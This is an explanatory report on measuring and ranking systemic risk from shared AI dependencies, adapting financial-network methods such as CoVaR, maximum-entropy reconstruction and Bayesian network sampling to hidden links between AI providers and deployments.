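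Insurers have a direct interest in shared errors because a single weakness could lead many customers to claim at once. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen published a report on the subject. The university's *AI Resilience* (2026) summarises the report's main conclusion, that AI systems which seem independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) lists shared infrastructure, data and patterns of decision-making as the reasons. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) emphasises that systems from different providers can fail in similar ways because they use similar data and decision rules. Rosanes (2026) states the lesson for insurers in the title, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*.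 The error studies support this for wrong answers, but the evidence for outages is weaker because most of the overlap that Chu and colleagues found was within companies.

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) rank eleven features of AI by how much they could worsen risks to the financial system. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few providers and the widespread use of similar models. Because they rank features rather than companies, a supervisor can't use the list to decide which provider to inspect. They place AI's untested legal status tenth and warn about legal setbacks for providers. Six months after the report, a government order kept Anthropic's best models offline for far longer than a typical outage. Cecchetti and colleagues also note that financial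 supervisors have no authority over the main AI developers, which makes it harder to get the data needed to rank providers.

### How long a record has to be

Even with complete outage records, a ranking by CoVaR would need years of data. In the earlier example with eleven deployments, C1 is down on 1.99% of days, so collecting 20 of those days takes about 20/0.0199 = 1,005 days, or 2.75 years. The 90% quantile of system loss then depends on the worst two or three of those 20 days. The longest bank series had about as many extreme weeks, 22, but researchers could also use all the other weeks to fit a line.

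OpenAI's Playground, a website for trying out models, is a real service with almost the same failure rate. It had outages on 24 of the 1,250 days in Chu and colleagues' data.

The analyst needs at least 29 failures before the worst observed loss can serve as an upper limit for the true 90% quantile with 95% confidence. For C1, collecting 29 failures takes four years, and collecting 100 would take nearly 14.

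Rankings are less reliable than individual scores. The hub in the same example, H, fails on 1% of days, so recording 20 failures takes about five and a half years. H's true 90% CoVaR is 5, and C1's is 6. But there is a 15% chance that at least three of H's 20 failures coincide with another failure, which would raise H's estimated CoVaR to 6 or more and remove the gap.

These figures assume that failures are independent over time, but at OpenAI a week with many incidents tended to be followed by more incidents for up to 12 weeks. Twenty failures clustered in two or three bad spells provide less information than twenty spread over several years.

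Combining the records of many similar deployments gives limited evidence of how they fail together. Fifty copies of C1 would produce about 1,000 failures in 1,005 days. But if their shared provider has an outage on 1% of days, the combined record would contain only about ten provider outages, however many customers report each one. Those outages would be almost the only evidence of how the deployments fail together.

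Shared errors are much easier to measure than outages, because researchers don't have to wait for them. They can put thousands of questions to two models in a day and repeat the test whenever a provider releases a new version. Researchers can therefore already rank models by how many of their mistakes other models share, at least for questions with known answers.

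## Rankings when dependencies are hidden

A ranking of models by shared mistakes helps customers only if they know which model each product runs on. Developers disclose some of this, but it is much harder to find out which cloud services host the models and which agents from different companies call each other.

### What developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent AI agents. They used public documents and correspondence with developers, with a cut-off at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The gaps were most common for safety and for how agents interact with other systems.

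The general pattern of dependence is fairly clear. Nearly all the agents use the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, and only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. But nine of the 30 products let the customer choose between model providers, so even a complete description of the product doesn't show which provider a particular deployment uses. HubSpot's Breeze automatically selects from OpenAI's models, so its customers know which company they depend on, but perhaps not which model. That would matter in a case like the Anthropic withdrawal, which removed two models and left the others running.

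Links between different companies' agents are less visible:

| Finding | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Supports the Model Context Protocol for connecting to tools | 20 |
| Supports the Agent-to-Agent protocol for communicating with other agents | 6 |
| Has no documented default practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |

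Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they come from. The owner of a price-comparison site may therefore not know that hundreds of purchasing agents consult it every day and would all make the same mistake if its prices were wrong.

A blank entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, though the developer may still have some. Only 23% of the companies responded to them. The index also describes products, and one product can have thousands of deployments with different settings. With tools for building agents, the seller can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither has complete information.

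Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, which also suggest who could map dependencies. A single organisation that governs all its agents can list the links between them. Organisations that share a platform could agree to disclose their links as a condition of joining. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to require disclosure.

Some links may be missing because companies or investors hide them. *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) attributes incomplete financial data partly to privacy, since a full list of who invests in what would expose every investor. *Missing Data as Part of the Social Behavior in Real-World Financial Complex Systems* (2018) suggests that firms may leave out links strategically. An AI company might also want to hide that its product is a thin layer over a competitor's model. If the most dependent companies also have the most to hide, a map based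 on voluntary disclosures will be least accurate where the risk is greatest.

### One missing link

In the earlier example with eleven deployments, the analyst's map shows six C deployments on one provider and a hub, H, whose output D1 to D4 need. Suppose H also runs on that provider, but the analyst doesn't know. Because of this one hidden link, a provider outage takes down all eleven deployments instead of only the six C deployments.

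H now fails as often as C1 and for the same reasons, so provider outages cause about half of its failures too. All eleven deployments are down on the days of those outages, so the 90% CoVaR is 11 for both H and C1. The table compares the analyst's map with reality.

| Member | 90% CoVaR, given that it is down | Expected loss, given that it is down | 90% loss if someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
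| Each of C1–C6 | 6 → 11 | 3.59 → 6.07 | 1 → 1 |
| H | 5 → 11 | 5.12 → 8.04 | 5 → 5 |
| Each of D1–D4 | 5 → 11 | 5.12 → 8.04 | 1 → 1 |
| Provider | 6 → 11 | 6.05 → 11 | 6 → 11 |

The baselines are still 0, so every member now has a ΔCoVaR of 11 and the earlier order disappears. The last column changes only for the provider. An analyst who switches off each member on the map in turn would still rank the provider first, but would underestimate the damage by almost half.

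Outage records would reveal the link within months, whereas estimating a CoVaR takes years. The provider has an outage about once every 100 days. If H didn't depend on it, H would be down during only 1% of those outages, so a single outage that takes down all eleven deployments is good evidence of a link. The chance that an independent H would be down during two outages in a row is only 1 in 10,000.

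Searching a large network without knowing where to look would take longer. If 1,000 unrelated deployments each fail on 1% of days, about ten will be down by coincidence during the provider's first outage. After two outages, the expected number down both times by coincidence is 0.1.

A link to a very reliable supplier can stay hidden for much longer. If the provider had an outage on one day in a thousand, the average wait for the first would be nearly three years. The links that stay hidden longest are therefore to the suppliers that customers have the least reason to worry about, and those customers are probably also the least likely to have a backup.

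Even a perfect outage record may not show whether D1 to D4 fail during a provider outage only because H does, or whether they also run on the provider themselves. The same deployments go down on the same days in both cases. But if H gets a backup provider, all five deployments keep running during an outage in the first case, and only H does in the second. Telling the cases apart requires asking the owners of D1 to D4, or testing what happens when those deployments lose the provider while H stays up.

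### Filling in a network from its totals

Bank supervisors have had incomplete data on the links between banks for decades. *The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017), a joint study by researchers at central banks and other authorities, observes that the data often improve only after a crisis. Mexico's central bank began collecting detailed daily exposures between banks after the 1994 peso crisis, and the G20 countries started an initiative to close data gaps in 2009. Many gaps remain. Germany's credit register, for example, recorded only exposures above €1.5 million until the end of 2014, and the threshold then fell to €1 million.

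Supervisors usually know each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but these totals don't determine how much each bank lends to each of the others. Eleven banks have 110 possible lending relationships, and their totals provide only 21 independent equations, so 89 amounts remain free.

The standard way to fill in the missing loan amounts is maximum entropy, which spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow. The analyst first sets the loan from bank i to bank j in proportion to i's total lending multiplied by j's total borrowing, then rescales each row of the table to match the lending totals and each column to match the borrowing totals. The analyst repeats the rescaling until both sets of totals match.

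An example with AI providers shows how this can mislead. Suppose provider A handles 40% of the requests from ten equally large deployments and provider B handles 60%. In reality, four deployments use only A and six use only B. Even spreading assumes that every deployment sends 40% of its requests to A and 60% to B. If a deployment stops working when it loses more than half of its requests, the results are:

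| Provider with an outage | Deployments that stop in reality | Deployments that stop with even spreading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 10 |

Researchers have found similar distortions for banks. *Reconstruction of financial network for robust estimation of systemic risk* (2011) found that in artificial networks, failures spread much less through links reconstructed by maximum entropy than through the true links. The opposite approach, which uses as few links as possible, probably overstated the spread. Caccioli (2018) compared the real network of loans between Japanese banks and firms with reconstructions of it, and the real network had the highest systemic risk in most cases.

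Anand and colleagues carried out the broadest test, with 25 real financial networks from 13 jurisdictions. The data were confidential, so participants ran the same software on their own networks and shared only summary results. The software hid the individual links, rebuilt each network from its totals with seven different methods, and compared the results with the truth. Four of the methods produced a single network, and the best of those four depended on what the researchers wanted to preserve:

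| Feature to preserve | Best method |
|---|---|
| Which links exist | The method that uses the fewest links |
| How large the exposures are | Maximum entropy, joined on one of the two measures by a copula method |
| The order of banks by DebtRank | The copula method, closely followed by maximum entropy |

The copula method replaces the simple product with a statistical model of banks' total lending and borrowing, then rescales in the same way. In the German interbank network, the method with the fewest links was best at identifying links, but maximum entropy came closest to the true DebtRank order. In some other markets, such as the Hungarian currency swap market, the method with the fewest links also came closest to the DebtRank order.

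The two-provider example suggests why a method that gets so many links wrong can still rank banks well. If losses are proportional, an outage at A stops 40% of all work and an outage at B stops 60%, whoever the customers are, so the totals alone give the right order. Losses in DebtRank are also roughly proportional. But if deployments keep working until they reach a threshold and then stop, the totals are not enough to determine the order.

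The success of the method with the fewest links also needs qualification, because only 3.3% of the possible links in the German network exist. A map with no links at all would therefore be right about 96.7% of them, and one of the accuracy measures gives equal credit for correctly identifying a link and the absence of one. For an analyst looking for hidden dependencies, missing a link is usually a more serious error than including a false one.

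The paper names the best method for each network but does not report how closely that method's DebtRank ranking matched the true one. The results therefore support choosing one method over another, but they don't show that the resulting ranking is accurate enough to act on.

### A range instead of a single map

Gandy and Veraart (2016), in *A Bayesian methodology for systemic risk assessment in financial networks*, object to relying on any single reconstruction. They give an example with three banks, each of which has lent a total of 1 to the other two and borrowed a total of 1 from them. Bank 1 is insolvent. Banks 2 and 3 have small capital buffers of 1/8 and 1/4. The totals don't determine how bank 1's debt of 1 is split between banks 2 and 3.

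| Bank 1 owes bank 2 | Bank 1 owes bank 3 | Banks that fail because of bank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bank 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Bank 2 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | Banks 2 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Bank 3 |

Maximum entropy gives the most even network, shown in the second row. The first and last rows show the networks with the fewest links. None of these produces the worst case, in which both banks fail, so a supervisor can't assume that the most even and the sparsest networks bound the possible outcomes.

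Gandy and Veraart instead generate thousands of networks that all match the totals. They first state how likely a link is between any two banks and how large loans tend to be. A computer then starts with one network that matches the totals and repeatedly changes a few loans while keeping every total the same. Suppose A has lent 5 to C and 3 to D, while B has lent 2 to C and 6 to D. The computer can move 1 of A's lending from D to C if it also moves 1 of B's lending from C to D. It chooses the size of each change at random, using probabilities that make plausible networks come up more often. If the analyst knows some of the loans, the computer keeps those fixed.

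Gandy and Veraart applied this method to eleven German banks in the 2011 European stress test, with some simplifying assumptions about the data. A 3% fall in the value of the banks' outside assets made four of them insolvent immediately. They then calculated how often each of the other seven failed across 10,000 sampled networks. When failing banks paid out everything they had, three of the seven failed in some of the sampled networks, but all seven survived in the network estimated by maximum entropy.

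The results changed when failure was costly. If a failing bank could use only 70% of what other banks paid it, all seven could fail. More links then made some banks safer and others less safe. A strong bank benefits when losses are spread widely, because it can absorb a small loss but perhaps not a large one. A weak bank may fail after even a small loss, and more links make it more likely to suffer one.

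The probabilities also depend on how many links the analyst assumes, because the totals don't determine that number. Gandy and Veraart therefore repeat the calculation under different assumptions. They calculate each bank's probability of failing, which measures its exposure. To rank banks by the danger they pose, an analyst could simulate each bank's failure in every sampled network and record the damage.

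The same approach would work for AI. In the eleven-deployment example, suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that H runs on the provider. Switching off the provider would take down six deployments in 70% of the sampled maps and eleven in the other 30%. The provider ranks above H in all of them, because switching off H takes down only five. The analyst could therefore recommend inspecting the provider first without knowing whether H runs on it.

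If only three C deployments used the provider, the ranking would depend on whether the hidden link existed. Switching off the provider would take down eight deployments if it did, but only three if it didn't, which is fewer than switching off H would. It would be worth asking H's owner about the link before choosing whom to inspect. Sampling can show which missing facts would change the ranking, so a regulator with limited authority or staff can ask for those first.

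### Measuring dependence from a total

Companies that won't reveal their own data may still be willing to contribute to a total. Kohli shows how to use such a total to calculate the average correlation between agents. The method would also work for error rates or delays.

Each agent first rescales its daily figure, z, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total for N agents is S. When S is squared, each of the N agents contributes its own square, which averages 1, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a product, which averages their correlation. With ρ̄ for the average correlation:

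average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ̄

For 100 agents, S² averages 100 if they are independent and 10,000 if they are perfectly correlated. A measured average of 3,070 would imply a correlation of 0.30.

Secure aggregation lets platforms combine their figures so that the supervisor sees only the total. Kohli also adds random noise, which prevents anyone from working out a single client's data from changes in the total. Because the supervisor knows the variance of the noise, it can subtract that variance from the result. In a test with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise added a median error of 0.2% to the estimated number of independent investors. With ten million clients, the median error was 0.002%.

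Outages would be harder to measure this accurately. Kohli's formula for the margin of error assumes normally distributed totals, but most of the information about joint outages comes from a few bad days. In the eleven-deployment example, the hidden link more than doubles the variance of the number of deployments down each day, from 0.66 to 1.48. A supervisor who saw only these daily counts could tell that the deployments were more closely connected than the map showed, but might need several provider outages to estimate how much more.

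We can't rank agents using only their total. Suppose that, of four agents, A and B always move together, while C and D are independent of everyone. If C and D moved together instead, and A and B were independent, the average correlation would still be 1/6, and the total would behave identically if the figures are normally distributed. Swapping any two agents' data leaves the total unchanged, so a score that uses only the total must give every agent the same rank.

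A supervisor could partly solve this problem by asking for a separate total for each provider's customers. It could then compare each provider's total with everyone else's, or look at how bad things were elsewhere on the provider's worst days. This would rank providers in the style of CoVaR without exposing individual customers. Kohli doesn't propose this method, which requires every customer to know which provider it uses. A customer may know its model provider but not the cloud that provider runs on, so a shared cloud would appear only as an unexplained correlation between providers.

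### Registers of critical suppliers

A regulator with enough authority can require companies to name their suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has done this for finance since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. For services that support critical functions, the register must also cover important subcontractors.

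European supervisors use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how widely a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria are closer to the effect of an intervention than to ΔCoVaR, so they could identify a supplier as critical even if it has never had a serious outage.

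The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but no company whose main business is developing such models. A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud might list Microsoft as its supplier and OpenAI only as a subcontractor, if at all. Whether supervisors notice that several banks rely on OpenAI then depends on how thoroughly banks report the lower levels of their supply chains.

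The United Kingdom has a similar regime, under which the Treasury can designate suppliers as critical to the financial sector. The Treasury considers how important a supplier's services are and how many and what kinds of firms rely on them.

Cecchetti and colleagues propose labels on financial products to make the use of AI more transparent. These labels would help people map dependencies if they named the model and its provider, but not if they said only that a product uses AI. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that if an AI system running an energy grid or a telephone network failed, it could stop digital payments and trading and quickly cause a financial crisis. A register of banks' own suppliers would probably miss that link, because the AI provider's customer is the energy or telephone company.
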